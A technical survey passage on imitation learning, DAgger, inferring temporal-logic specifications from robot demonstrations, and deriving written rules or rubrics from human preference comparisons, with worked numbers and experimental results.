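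The team tested the maximum entropy model on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles. Given the start and end of a trip, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 77.7% for the best action-by-action model and 72.4% for the fastest route. The improvement is small but statistically significant.

When actions have uncertain results, the formula above needs an approximation. A later version, maximum causal entropy, handles this case directly. Gleave and Toyer (2022) called it the most popular formulation in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia adapted it to infer specifications.

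### Copying actions, and how errors compound

A learner can copy the trainer without a reward function. In behavioural cloning, it fits a policy by supervised learning, using each demonstrated state as an input and the trainer's action as the correct output. This does not require a model of the environment or reinforcement learning.

Copying the demonstrator directly may require more demonstrations than inferring a reward function. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, Abbeel and Ng found that their algorithm approached the demonstrator's performance with far fewer demonstrations than several simple copying methods. Their algorithm had an advantage in this comparison because it was given the grid's transition probabilities and the regions that determined the reward.

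Copying also has a problem with long tasks. The learner sees only the states the trainer visits, so a mistake may take it to a state she never demonstrated. For example, a dog that has copied only the right-hand path has not learned what to do if it ends up in the bottom left corner. It is likely to make more mistakes there, which can take it further off course.

Suppose a task takes H steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the copy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states the trainer visits. The chance of a mistake is at most about Hε, and one early mistake can cost up to H. This gives a bound on the expected total cost J:

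J(copy) ≤ J(trainer) + H²ε.

With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the extra cost could be as high as 10. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that in some tasks the extra cost does grow quadratically with the number of steps.

### DAgger

Ross and his co-authors propose that the trainer should also label the states the learner reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

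1. The trainer demonstrates the task, and the learner fits a policy to her actions.
2. The learner runs its policy and records the states it visits. The trainer may take control for some of the steps in early rounds.
3. For each recorded state, the trainer gives the action she would have taken.
4. The learner adds these labels to all its earlier data, fits a new policy, and returns to step 2.

In DAgger, the trainer's label for a given state does not depend on how good the learner is. The learner's policy affects only which states she labels, so she does not have to make the policy-dependent judgements that COACH requires.

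Ross and colleagues prove that one of the resulting policies satisfies

J(learner) ≤ J(trainer) + uHε + a constant.

ε is the average error of the best single policy on the states visited during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the trainer takes over immediately afterwards. If u and ε stay the same as the task gets longer, the extra cost grows linearly with H. In the example above, with u = 1, the term uHε is 0.1 instead of 10.

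If a single mistake can ruin the whole task, u can be as large as H and the bound becomes quadratic again. ε will be large unless the learner's policies can copy the trainer well in the states those policies lead to. The proof also requires a no-regret learning method, one whose average error over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. About uH rounds are enough if the learner can collect unlimited data in each round. With only a few runs per round, the proof requires a number of rounds that grows with u²H².

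In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person supplied the steering for a kart on a track it could fall off. Adding more ordinary demonstrations did not help the copying method, because the laps were all similar and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. The game suits DAgger well because it returns a fallen kart to the middle of the track, which limits the consequences of a mistake.

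In Super Mario Bros., a planning program with full access to the game replaced the human trainer. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so a learner that only copied it often got stuck against one. DAgger collected labels for these situations and learned to get free.

### Can copying avoid the penalty?

For over a decade, the usual explanation for DAgger's advantage was that copying scales badly with the length of the task. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this is not always true if the learner uses the logarithmic loss, which is already standard for training language models. The loss for each demonstrated step is

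log[1/π(a|s)].

A policy that gives the trainer's action a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, while one that gives it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6.

Let R be the largest possible total reward, n the number of demonstrations, and |Π| the number of policies the learner chooses from. If the trainer always takes the same action in the same state and her policy is one of those the learner can represent, then with probability 1 − δ the learner's return falls short of hers by at most

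8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The length of the task does not appear in the bound. With 1,000 possible policies, 1,000 demonstrations, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most about 0.085, whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand.

The proof considers whole trajectories. Until its first mistake, the learner takes the same actions as the trainer, so it stays in states that she would visit. After that, it can lose at most R, no matter how many more mistakes it makes. The logarithmic loss controls the chance of making any mistake. This result does not contradict the quadratic bound of Ross and colleagues, which starts from a given error rate per step instead of a number of demonstrations.

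The known bounds on the shortfall compare as follows, leaving out constants and the confidence level:

| Method | Shortfall in return | If each step can earn up to 1 (R = H) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, counting wrong actions | RH log\|Π\| / n | H² log\|Π\| / n |
| DAgger | uH log\|Π\| / n | uH log\|Π\| / n |
| Copying with logarithmic loss | R log\|Π\| / n | H log\|Π\| / n |

All of these concern matching the trainer's performance, and none identifies her reward function. Foster and colleagues also prove that no method, interactive or not, can beat a rate of order H/n for every set of policies, even when mistakes are easy to recover from.

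The result has limits. If the policy has separate parameters for every time step, log|Π| grows with H and DAgger can still do better. If the trainer sometimes acts at random, the shortfall shrinks only as 1/√n, and the number of demonstrations needed can again grow quadratically with the length of the task, although this also applies to interactive methods. Most importantly, the learner has to be able to represent the trainer's policy. In the experiments it could, because both were neural networks with the same architecture, but this isn't guaranteed when the trainer is human.

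As the theory predicts, the shortfall did not grow significantly with the number of steps for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. It did grow in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences need a more complex policy.

### What interaction still buys

If the learner cannot represent the trainer's policy, interaction may help it focus on the behavior that matters. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the trainer's first action is very hard to predict, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. A learner with only demonstrations has to learn the complicated first action, while an interactive learner using DAgger can get that action wrong and learn the correction.

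Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, develop this idea into an algorithm, OVI. A trainer may have an elaborate way of choosing between equally good actions, and copying her choices exactly would require a complex policy. But the values of those actions may be simple. The shortfall of a policy π equals

Σ E[Q(s,trainer's action) − Q(s,learner's action)],

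summing over the states that the learner visits. Q is the action value if the trainer takes over afterwards. OVI asks the trainer for actions in these states, then looks for a policy with a small shortfall under every value function it considers possible. Its guarantee requires that the trainer's true value function is among them, but not that the learner can represent her policy.

The researchers also prove that, without stronger assumptions, a method that has only demonstrations needs more data as the number of states or the complexity of the possible trainer policies grows. In their experiments, OVI outperformed copying, DAgger and a non-interactive value-based method, especially when the learner's network was much smaller than the trainer's. But OVI's guarantee, like DAgger's, is about return. The learner never observes a reward and does not have to discover the true one.

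Interaction has also helped in scheduling-type problems, where an optimisation program can act as the trainer. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026), interaction reduced average costs for every kind of trainer tested, though additional queries eventually brought little improvement. Interaction more than doubled training time with one kind of trainer. It also increased training time substantially with a trainer that had full information, because the program had to solve a new problem for each new state the learner reached.

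A person has limited time to provide labels. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes methods that reduce the number needed. With ThriftyDAgger, a robot asks for help only when its state seems unfamiliar or it seems unlikely to complete the task. With HG-DAgger, the trainer watches and takes over when she thinks the robot is struggling.

Taking over from the robot is easier for the trainer than sharing control with it. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), constant switching between the robot's actions and the trainer's can make the system oscillate, which makes it hard to give useful corrections. Some recent systems let the trainer push against the robot's movements without interrupting them, but she then has to adapt to the robot's policy.

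When the trainer decides whether to take over, her choice not to intervene is also evidence of how well she thinks the robot is doing. Sirius, another method in the *Physical AI* survey, estimates her trust in the robot from her past interventions and weights the recorded actions accordingly.

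## Inferring a specification from demonstrations

Some tasks depend on the order of events, which a specification can describe more directly than the reward functions used in inverse reinforcement learning. If every trajectory lasts τ steps, a specification φ is a subset of the possible trajectories, and φ(ξ) is 1 if the trajectory ξ is in the subset and 0 otherwise.

### A robot that has to dry off

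Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use a robot on a grid of coloured tiles. The robot must reach a yellow tile, which recharges it, without touching a red tile, which is lava. If it steps on a blue tile, which is water, it must dry off on a brown tile before it recharges.

Nobody could list every acceptable trajectory, so researchers describe the set with a formula in temporal logic. The formula combines facts about the current tile using "and" (∧), "not" (¬), "implies" (→) and temporal operators:

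| Operator | Meaning | Example | What the example requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| H a (historically) | a has held at every step so far | H ¬red | The robot has never touched lava |
| P a (once) | a has held at some step so far | P yellow | The robot has recharged at least once |
| a S b (since) | a has held ever since b last held | ¬blue S brown | The robot has dried off and not touched water since |
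| X a (next) | a holds at the next step | X yellow | The robot recharges on its next step |
| F a (eventually) | a holds now or later | F yellow | The robot recharges at some point |
| G a (globally) | a holds from now on | G ¬red | The robot never touches lava |
| a U b (until) | a holds until b does | ¬yellow U brown | The robot does not recharge before drying off |

H, P and S look back from the end of a trajectory, while X, F, G and U look forward from its start. The drying rule in this notation is

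H[(yellow ∧ P blue) → (¬blue S brown)].

In words, whenever the robot is recharging and has ever been in water, it has visited a drying tile and stayed out of water since that visit.

### Why rewards on single tiles fail

As with the rule about the dog and the doormat, no reward function over tiles can express the drying rule, because the robot's current tile does not show whether the robot is wet.

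An engineer could fix this by adding "wet" to the state. But a learner that has to infer the task isn't told in advance which part of the past matters, and keeping the whole history in the state is impractical. With four possible moves at each step, there are more than a million sequences of ten actions.

Combining tasks is also difficult. If one reward function covers recharging and another covers drying off, adding them requires deciding how much each is worth, and the learner's behaviour can change with the scale of the rewards and the discount factor. More careful methods of combining rewards existed, but they only limited how far the learner could fall short on each task, and even a small shortfall can include a step into lava.

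Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues show that even a single learned reward function can fail this way. They removed the water and drying tiles and applied maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to demonstrations of recharging while avoiding lava. With a discount factor of 0.69, a robot maximising the learned reward avoided the lava and recharged. When they then removed one yellow tile and changed nothing else, the robot earned the most reward by walking through lava.

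An example with made-up numbers shows how this happens. Suppose recharging has a reward of 1, touching lava has a reward of −0.3, and the discount factor is 0.69. One yellow tile is three safe steps away, for a return of 0.69², or about 0.48. Another is two steps away through lava, for a return of −0.3 + 0.69 = 0.39, so the robot takes the safe route. If someone removes the safe tile and the next safe one is six steps away, the safe return drops to 0.69⁵, or about 0.16, and the robot crosses the lava.

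A penalty above 0.53 would have prevented this. But any penalty above about 0.21 makes the safe route optimal in the original grid, so demonstrations there give little reason to choose a larger one. A different discount factor would also help, as the researchers acknowledge, but someone would have to notice the problem and choose that factor.

### Combining specifications

Specifications combine without any scales to choose. A trajectory satisfies "A and B" if it belongs to both sets, which makes its score the smaller of φ_A and φ_B. For "A or B" the score is the larger of the two, and for "if A, then B" it is the larger of 1 − φ_A and φ_B. The full task for the robot is therefore

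H ¬red ∧ P yellow ∧ H[(yellow ∧ P blue) → (¬blue S brown)].

Removing a yellow tile doesn't change this formula, and no trajectory through lava satisfies it on any map. The robot needs a new plan, but one that satisfies the formula may not exist. If lava surrounds every yellow tile, all trajectories score 0, and a robot that only maximises its chance of satisfying the formula has no reason to avoid the lava. An engineer would have to add a rule about which requirement to keep when the robot cannot meet them all.

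### Scoring a specification

The specification *true*, which allows any behaviour, fits every demonstration, just as the all-zero reward function does. A useful score therefore has to favour specifications that the trainer satisfies and that would be hard to satisfy by accident.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues derive one from the maximum entropy principle. Ziebart and colleagues had made the probability of a path depend exponentially on its features. Here the only feature is whether the trajectory satisfies φ:

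P(ξ | φ) = w(ξ) exp[λφ(ξ)] / Z.

The weight w(ξ) is the product of the transition probabilities along the trajectory, Z makes the probabilities sum to 1, and λ is the value for which the trainer satisfies φ with probability p.

When λ is zero, each trajectory has the probability r(ξ) that it would have if the trainer chose actions at random. Let q be the total probability of the trajectories that satisfy φ under random actions. Raising λ multiplies the probability of all these trajectories by the same factor. Their total has to rise from q to p, so the factor is p/q. The total for the other trajectories falls from 1 − q to 1 − p. This gives

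P(ξ | φ) = r(ξ) · p/q if ξ satisfies φ, and r(ξ) · (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it does not.

Because r(ξ) is the same for every specification, it cancels when the learner compares them. If k out of n demonstrations satisfy φ, the score is

(p/q)ᵏ · [(1 − p)/(1 − q)]ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The learner estimates p as k/n. The logarithm of the score is then n times the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q, respectively. A specification and its negation would otherwise get the same score, so the researchers rule out any specification that the trainer satisfies less often than random actions would. They give the rest equal prior probability.

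Suppose there are five demonstrations:

| Specification | Demonstrations that satisfy it | Random rate q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *True* | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Loose | 5 | 0.5 | 2⁵ = 32 |
| Strict | 5 | 0.1 | 10⁵ = 100,000 |
| Strict, violated once | 4 | 0.1 | 8⁴ × 0.2/0.9 ≈ 910 |

If all five demonstrations satisfy both the strict and the loose specification, the strict one is 3,125 times as probable as the loose one. If one demonstration violates the strict specification, the strict one is still about 28 times as probable. The inference therefore allows for occasional mistakes by the trainer without anyone having to label them.

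The tolerance may be too generous. With two violations, the strict specification still scores about 43, which is higher than the score of a rule that the trainer never broke. This happens because the learner estimates the trainer's reliability separately for each specification, so it can attribute violations to low reliability.

The score also favors overfitting. Among specifications that all the demonstrations satisfy, the one with the lowest random rate scores highest, so a specification satisfied only by the five demonstrated trajectories would outscore every more general one. The learner avoids choosing such a specification only because its list of candidates doesn't include one.

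### Searching the candidates

Checking whether a demonstration satisfies a formula is quick, but calculating the random rate q is much harder because it requires counting the trajectories that satisfy the formula. No efficient exact method for this is known in general. The search therefore avoids calculating q whenever possible.

Some formulas imply others, so the learner does not have to score every one. For example, "recharge and avoid lava" implies "recharge". Every trajectory that satisfies the stricter formula also satisfies the looser one, so the stricter formula's random rate cannot be higher. If the same demonstrations satisfy both, the stricter formula scores at least as well, and the learner can skip the looser one.

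The researchers arrange the candidates in a lattice, a network in which each formula links to the weaker formulas it implies. *False*, which no trajectory satisfies, is at the bottom, and *true* is at the top. The learner then does the following:

1. It starts at *false* and works upwards level by level.
2. At each formula, it counts how many demonstrations satisfy it.
3. If a formula directly below has the same count, it moves on.
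4. Otherwise it calculates q and the score, and keeps the formula if it is the best so far.

The experiment started with two known requirements, that the robot recharge and that it avoid lava, and an operator gave five demonstrations to convey the drying rule. Each candidate specification combined the known requirements with one extra formula from a small grammar over the four colours. This produced 930 candidates, including odd ones such as "the robot should be wet before entering lava".

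The search found exactly the intended drying rule in about 95 seconds. It calculated 172 random rates, about 18% of the number needed to check every candidate. Each rate took 0.4 seconds on average, so together they took roughly 69 of the 95 seconds.

This is a single small example in which the operator chose demonstrations to convey the rule and the grammar could express it. The researchers also had to work out beforehand which formulas implied which others. They say this step can be slow, but they could reuse the result on another map with the same colours.

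### When the trainer is unlucky

The likelihood above is flawed when actions have uncertain results, because it makes every successful trajectory more probable by the same factor, including those that succeed by luck, as if the trainer could influence the outcome.

For example, suppose a robot can reach a charger by a path that works 90% of the time or a slippery bridge that works 10% of the time. If the trainer succeeds in 90% of her demonstrations, the formula predicts that she takes the bridge in 18% of them and that half of those crossings succeed. In reality, only 10% of crossings would succeed, so she would have to avoid the bridge entirely to reach a 90% success rate.

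Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia correct this with maximum causal entropy, under which the trainer's choices can depend on what has happened so far but not on what will happen. The value V of a complete trajectory is λφ(ξ). Working backwards from there,

Q(ξ,a) = E[V(ξ′)],

V(ξ) = log Σ exp[Q(ξ,a)],

π(a|ξ) = exp[Q(ξ,a) − V(ξ)].

Here ξ is the history so far, ξ′ is the history after action a and its result, and the sum covers the available actions. Averaging over results treats them as chance outcomes that the agent does not choose. A binary search finds the value of λ that gives the right success rate.

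Calculating this directly would require a tree of every possible history. With four actions, two possible results for each and ten steps, the tree has over a billion branches. But many of them are equivalent. Once the robot has touched lava, for instance, nothing it does afterwards can satisfy the specification. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia use a binary decision diagram, a standard data structure, to remove choices that make no difference and merge identical subtrees. They prove that the diagram grows at most linearly with the number of steps if a fixed automaton can track the specification.

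They tested this on a grid where the robot slipped to the left with probability 1/32. There were six unlabelled demonstrations, one of which failed because repeated slips left the robot no time to dry off. The table shows the log likelihood of the demonstrations under each specification, relative to random actions:

| Specification | Relative log likelihood |
|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Do not recharge while wet | −10 |
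| Avoid lava and do not recharge while wet | −2 |
| *True* (random actions) | 0 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| All three rules | 27 |

The intended task makes the demonstrations about 160,000 (e¹²) times as likely as the next best specification does. The table also shows why a learner can't just choose the rules that score well individually. "Avoid lava" is the worst specification on its own, but adding it to the other two rules raises the log likelihood from 15 to 27.

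The causal version can infer the intended task from a single failed demonstration. In another test, the robot tried to reach a yellow tile while avoiding red ones, but wind blew it off course and it failed. The causal version rated the intended task more than three times as likely as either of its two parts or random action. The earlier formula depends only on whether each demonstration satisfied the specification, so it ranked the intended task below all of these alternatives.

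However, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia compared only a handful of specifications that they had written themselves. They leave open how to choose which specifications to test and what prior probability to give each, though they consider good priors essential for avoiding overfitting.

### Searching without a list

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) addresses how to choose candidate specifications. Its method, DISS, searches over deterministic finite automata, which are machines with a finite number of internal states. Each automaton reads the tile colours one at a time, changes state according to fixed rules, and accepts the trajectory if it ends in an accepting state. There are infinitely many such automata, and the learner does not know in advance how much memory the task requires.

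Suppose the robot slips into water, visits a drying tile and then heads for a yellow tile. If the task were only to recharge and avoid lava, its detour would be surprising, since it could have gone straight to the yellow tile. The detour makes sense if the direct route is unacceptable. DISS turns this reasoning into a loop:

1. It picks a small automaton that agrees with all the labelled examples so far. At the start there are none.
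2. It calculates how a trainer with that task would behave, using maximum causal entropy, and finds points where changing the value of the alternatives would make the demonstrations less surprising.
3. It picks a trajectory that leaves the demonstration at one of these points and reverses its label. If the current automaton accepts the direct route, DISS labels that route unacceptable.
4. It adds the new example to its collection and repeats the process, sometimes going back to an earlier collection.

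The trainer never provides these labels. DISS guesses them and discards those that do not lead to a better explanation. It scores each automaton by its size plus how surprising the demonstrations are given that automaton, so an extra rule has to explain enough behaviour to justify its added complexity.

In one experiment, the learner was given the rules about recharging and lava, along with one incomplete demonstration. DISS found a probable automaton in fewer than six iterations. In another, the learner was given two complete demonstrations and neither rule. DISS again found more probable automata than two simpler methods, one that tried automata in order of size and one that picked the branching points at random. DISS learned the drying rule in both experiments, taking 353 seconds in the first and 542 in the second, compared with 464 to 820 seconds for the simpler methods. Most of that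 time went into calculating how a trainer with each candidate task would behave.

The learned automata did not match the true one exactly. Some differences involved sequences the robot could not produce on this grid within 15 steps, so no demonstration could have revealed them. The researchers also simplified the search by ignoring blank tiles and treating repeated colours as one, which favours automata that do not count repeats.

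### Setting a table

*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* avoids the need to model the trainer's actions. The method considers only formulas made from three kinds of clause: something must always hold, a subtask must eventually be complete, or one subtask must come before another. An ordering clause has the form

¬(small plate placed) U (large plate placed),

meaning that the small plate cannot go on the table before the large one. Some clauses apply only under certain conditions, for example when the meal includes soup.

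The likelihood depends on the number of clauses. If a demonstration satisfies two formulas, one with N₁ clauses and one with N₂, its likelihood under the first is 2^(N₁ − N₂) times its likelihood under the second. Three extra clauses therefore multiply the likelihood by eight for each demonstration that satisfies the formula. This is the same as using the earlier score with a random rate of 2^(−N), as if each clause had an even chance of being true by accident. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* replaces a count that takes a lot of computation with a rough guess, which will be wrong for rules that are very easy or very hard to satisfy.

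To test the method, six people gave a total of 71 demonstrations of setting a table with up to eight items, while a motion-capture system tracked the items and the demonstrators' wrists. The demonstrators had to put the required items in place, keep their wrists away from a centrepiece, and place the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order.

The results depended on what the learner assumed about the order of subtasks. When it assumed that subtasks form separate chains, the true specification was always among its five most probable formulas. When it assumed a branching structure, it added incorrect ordering rules. With all 71 demonstrations, its best formula contained one extra rule, that the fork goes down before the spoon. Only four demonstrations broke this rule, so the learner treated a common habit as a requirement. A robot following this formula would still set the table correctly,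 but it would be barred from some acceptable ways of doing so.

The method can also use examples labelled unacceptable. On simulated navigation tasks it took about 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50.

### Recent work

An automaton that generalises from demonstrations may accept unsafe behaviour that the trainer never demonstrated. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2026) prevent this by enforcing safety rules throughout learning instead of checking them at the end. Their algorithm builds an automaton by merging states that the demonstrations suggest are equivalent, and ensures that the result never accepts an unsafe trajectory.

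The automaton also assigns probabilities to its transitions, which the researchers use to measure the trainer's preferences. For example, if an underwater robot has to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order, the probabilities can record which order people chose more often. A planner then balances these preferences against the robot's costs while guaranteeing that the robot completes the task even if the fish move. Watanabe and colleagues report that the learned automata never included unsafe behaviour in their experiments, though the safety guarantee covers only the rules that someone wrote down.

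*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) deals with demonstrations that may be recorded wrongly, for example because a sensor missed an event. For each recording, the method considers the group of trajectories that differ from it in at most k true-or-false readings. With two readings per step, two steps and k = 1, the group has five trajectories, including the recording itself. The method looks for a short formula that fits at least one trajectory in each group, although it can leave out a limited share of the groups. Unlike DISS, it needs examples of both acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

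None of the ten formulas the method learned matched the true one exactly, though Fahim and colleagues judge them closer overall than those of existing methods and call the results preliminary. Some of the errors would matter in practice. In one test, the true rule was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. In three out of four cases, the method learned that whenever the air conditioning is on, the room must be occupied, which a controller could satisfy by never turning the air conditioning on.

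A learner can also ask the trainer about particular trajectories, as in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026).

### Vocabulary, time and degree

Most of these methods need someone to choose the vocabulary beforehand. The robot's grammar had four colours, and the table-setting method was given the possible subtasks and a way to recognise when each was complete. If the trainer cares about something the vocabulary leaves out, such as noise, no formula can express it, so the learner will choose the best explanation it can build from the other terms.

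Some recent work removes this requirement. *LATMOS* (2025) learns the structure of a task from sequences of observations without handcrafted symbols. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) learns an automaton from raw data such as images, but it uses a reinforcement learner's own experience instead of demonstrations. A trainer would presumably find it harder to check a specification whose basic terms have no names.

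The definition at the start of this section also restricts trajectories to a fixed length, so a learner can infer "recharge within 20 steps" but not "keep returning to the charger forever". Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia extend their method to tasks that have a fixed chance of ending at each step. They leave tasks that never end, as well as continuous movement, to future work.

A specification also cannot directly express goals of degree, such as "run as fast as possible". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues suggest rewriting some of these goals as a yes-or-no task with a risk of failure. If a runner has a 1% chance of losing the race at each step, she wins about 82% of the time if she finishes in 20 steps and 67% if she takes 40, so she runs quickly to maximise her chance of winning. But the 1% risk has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.99, so somebody again has to choose how much speed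 matters.

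## Inferring written rules from preference data

Researchers look for a short list of rules, written in ordinary English, that reproduces the choices people made in a set of comparisons. A language model can apply a rule such as "select the more polite answer" directly. Temporal logic suits a robot on coloured tiles, but a person judging a chatbot may care whether an answer is polite, accurate or too long, and these qualities are hard to express as symbols in a formula. A Bradley-Terry reward model also predicts people's choices, but its parameters don't show which qualities its predictions depend on.

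### Inverse Constitutional AI

In constitutional AI, a method from 2022, a language model judges answers by a list of written principles called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run this backwards. They start with comparisons and look for the constitution c, with at most n principles, that maximises

agreement(p_o, p_M(c)).

Here p_o is the set of original choices, p_M(c) is the set of choices that a language model M makes when it follows constitution c, and agreement is the percentage of choices that match. A constitution's score therefore depends on the model that follows it, whereas whether a trajectory satisfies a logical formula doesn't depend on who checks.

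The algorithm has five steps:

1. A language model looks at one comparison at a time and proposes rules of up to ten words that might explain the choice. One prompt is neutral, and another asks for bad traits of the chosen answer.
2. A program groups rules with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one rule from each group at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining rule to every comparison and votes for the first answer, the second, or "not relevant".
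5. The program discards rules that are wrong more often than right, or relevant to fewer than 10% of comparisons. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top n, usually five.

Suppose there are 65 comparisons and a rule is relevant to 40 of them. If it gives the right answer in 28 and the wrong one in 12, its score is 28 − 12 = 16. A rule relevant to only five comparisons is discarded even if it is always right. A rule unrelated to people's choices would be right about half the time and score close to zero, so subtracting the wrong answers accounts for chance, much as the random rate q does in the scoring of logical specifications.

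### How well the rules reproduce the choices

Findeis and colleagues began with 30 artificial comparisons that followed three arbitrary rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched 38% of the choices without a constitution and 87% with a learned one, although it was tested on the same comparisons used to learn the constitution. When the researchers skipped the testing and filtering of rules and picked them at random, the figure dropped to 52%.

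They then used AlpacaEval, a dataset of human comparisons, learning from 65 and testing on another 65. They also reversed all the labels, to see whether the method could learn preferences that the language model did not share. These are the average agreement rates:

| Judge | Original labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without a constitution | 72.6% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o with a learned constitution | 68.5% | 66.4% |
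| GPT-4o with its own choices reversed | 28.0% | 72.3% |
| Small reward model tuned on the same data | 69.2% | 38.5% |

With the original labels, the constitution made GPT-4o slightly worse. GPT-4o already shares many of the annotators' preferences, so an empty rule such as "select the better answer" would probably do as well as the learned rules. High agreement on ordinary data is therefore weak evidence that a constitution contains any information.

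The result for reversed labels is more informative, but reversing GPT-4o's own choices worked better than using the constitution. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few contrary rules may be enough to make the model adopt an "opposite persona" and pick the worse answer even where no rule applies. A constitution could then score well without describing people's preferences in detail.

The method needs little data. The small reward model barely adapted to the reversed labels, though Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model trained on far more data might beat their constitutions.

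### Describing a dataset in features

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) first find how answers differ, then describe the differences in words. They convert each answer in a comparison into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, then reduces each difference to about four features out of a possible 32. A language model describes each feature after seeing five comparisons in which that feature is strong, and a second model checks the description on 300 others. A regression then estimates how each feature affects an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

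Some of the results for five datasets are:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold | +19% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |

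The features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A reward model reached 0.766, so the readable features captured about two-thirds of its improvement over guessing. The remaining third is part of the predictive performance lost by using readable features.

Inferring written rules lets developers see problems in preference data before training on it. LMArena's users often preferred a harmful answer to a refusal, while HH-RLHF's annotators preferred the refusal, so a developer who mixes the two datasets trains on contradictory signals. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 LMArena comparisons in which the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and its other abilities did not measurably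 decline. Such an edit overrules the people who gave the feedback, but the developer can state which preference was overruled.

Movva and colleagues also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking ten features or rules per dataset from each method. Of the 50 from each method, 43 from theirs and 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI significantly predicted choices. The Inverse Constitutional AI rules tended to be general, such as answering with "creativity and clarity", and missed LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers.

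No analysis can find a preference that the comparisons never tested. If both answers in every comparison express secular values, for example, people's choices cannot show whether they would have preferred answers that express traditional values.

### Rubrics as rewards

A written rule can also replace or supplement a reward model during training. Developers usually put several rules into a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. If zⱼ is 1 when an answer meets criterion j and 0 when it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

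Σ wⱼzⱼ / Σ wⱼ.

Suppose a rubric for medical answers gives a weight of 3 to correct facts, 2 to saying when to see a doctor, and 1 to plain language. An answer that is correct and plainly written but never mentions a doctor scores 4/6, or about 0.67.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports strong gains in medicine and science from training on such scores. Language models wrote the rubrics, which matched human preferences better when the models were given a reference answer.

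*AutoRule* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) derives the rules from comparisons instead. A reasoning model explains why the preferred answer is better in each of 256 comparisons, extracts rules from its explanations and merges the duplicates. During training, a smaller model judges, yes or no, whether an answer satisfies each rule. The method then adds 10 times the share of rules satisfied, minus 7.5, to the reward model's score, so an answer that satisfies 80% of the rules gains 0.5.

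A Llama 3 8B model trained this way beat GPT-4's answers 21.6% of the time on AlpacaEval 2.0, after a correction for length. Models trained with the same algorithm but only the reward model won between 15.1% and 16.8% of the time. However, the researchers also required the checker to reject any answer that wasn't concise, which may explain some of the improvement. The comparisons also came from a dataset that GPT-4 had scored, so the rules describe a model's preferences rather than people's.

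Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, need only 70 comparisons. For each one, a language model proposes a rubric, checks whether a judge using it picks the preferred answer, and revises it if not. A program then selects a varied set by maximising the coding rate,

½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²|R|)),

where the columns of E represent the meanings of the |R| selected rules and ε is a tolerance. If ε²|R| is 1 and each column has length 1, two unrelated rules score 0.69 and two copies of the same rule score 0.55. The formula rewards variety but takes no account of accuracy. A peculiar rule that explains one comparison and fails on others could therefore survive, whereas Inverse Constitutional AI tests every rule on all the comparisons.

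With the finished rubric, the language model Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% on RewardBench2, a test of how well models judge answers. A reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million comparisons, scored 78.2%. Xie and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are highly compressible. But Qwen3-8B scored about 75% without the rubric, so most of its accuracy came from its own training rather than from the 70 comparisons.

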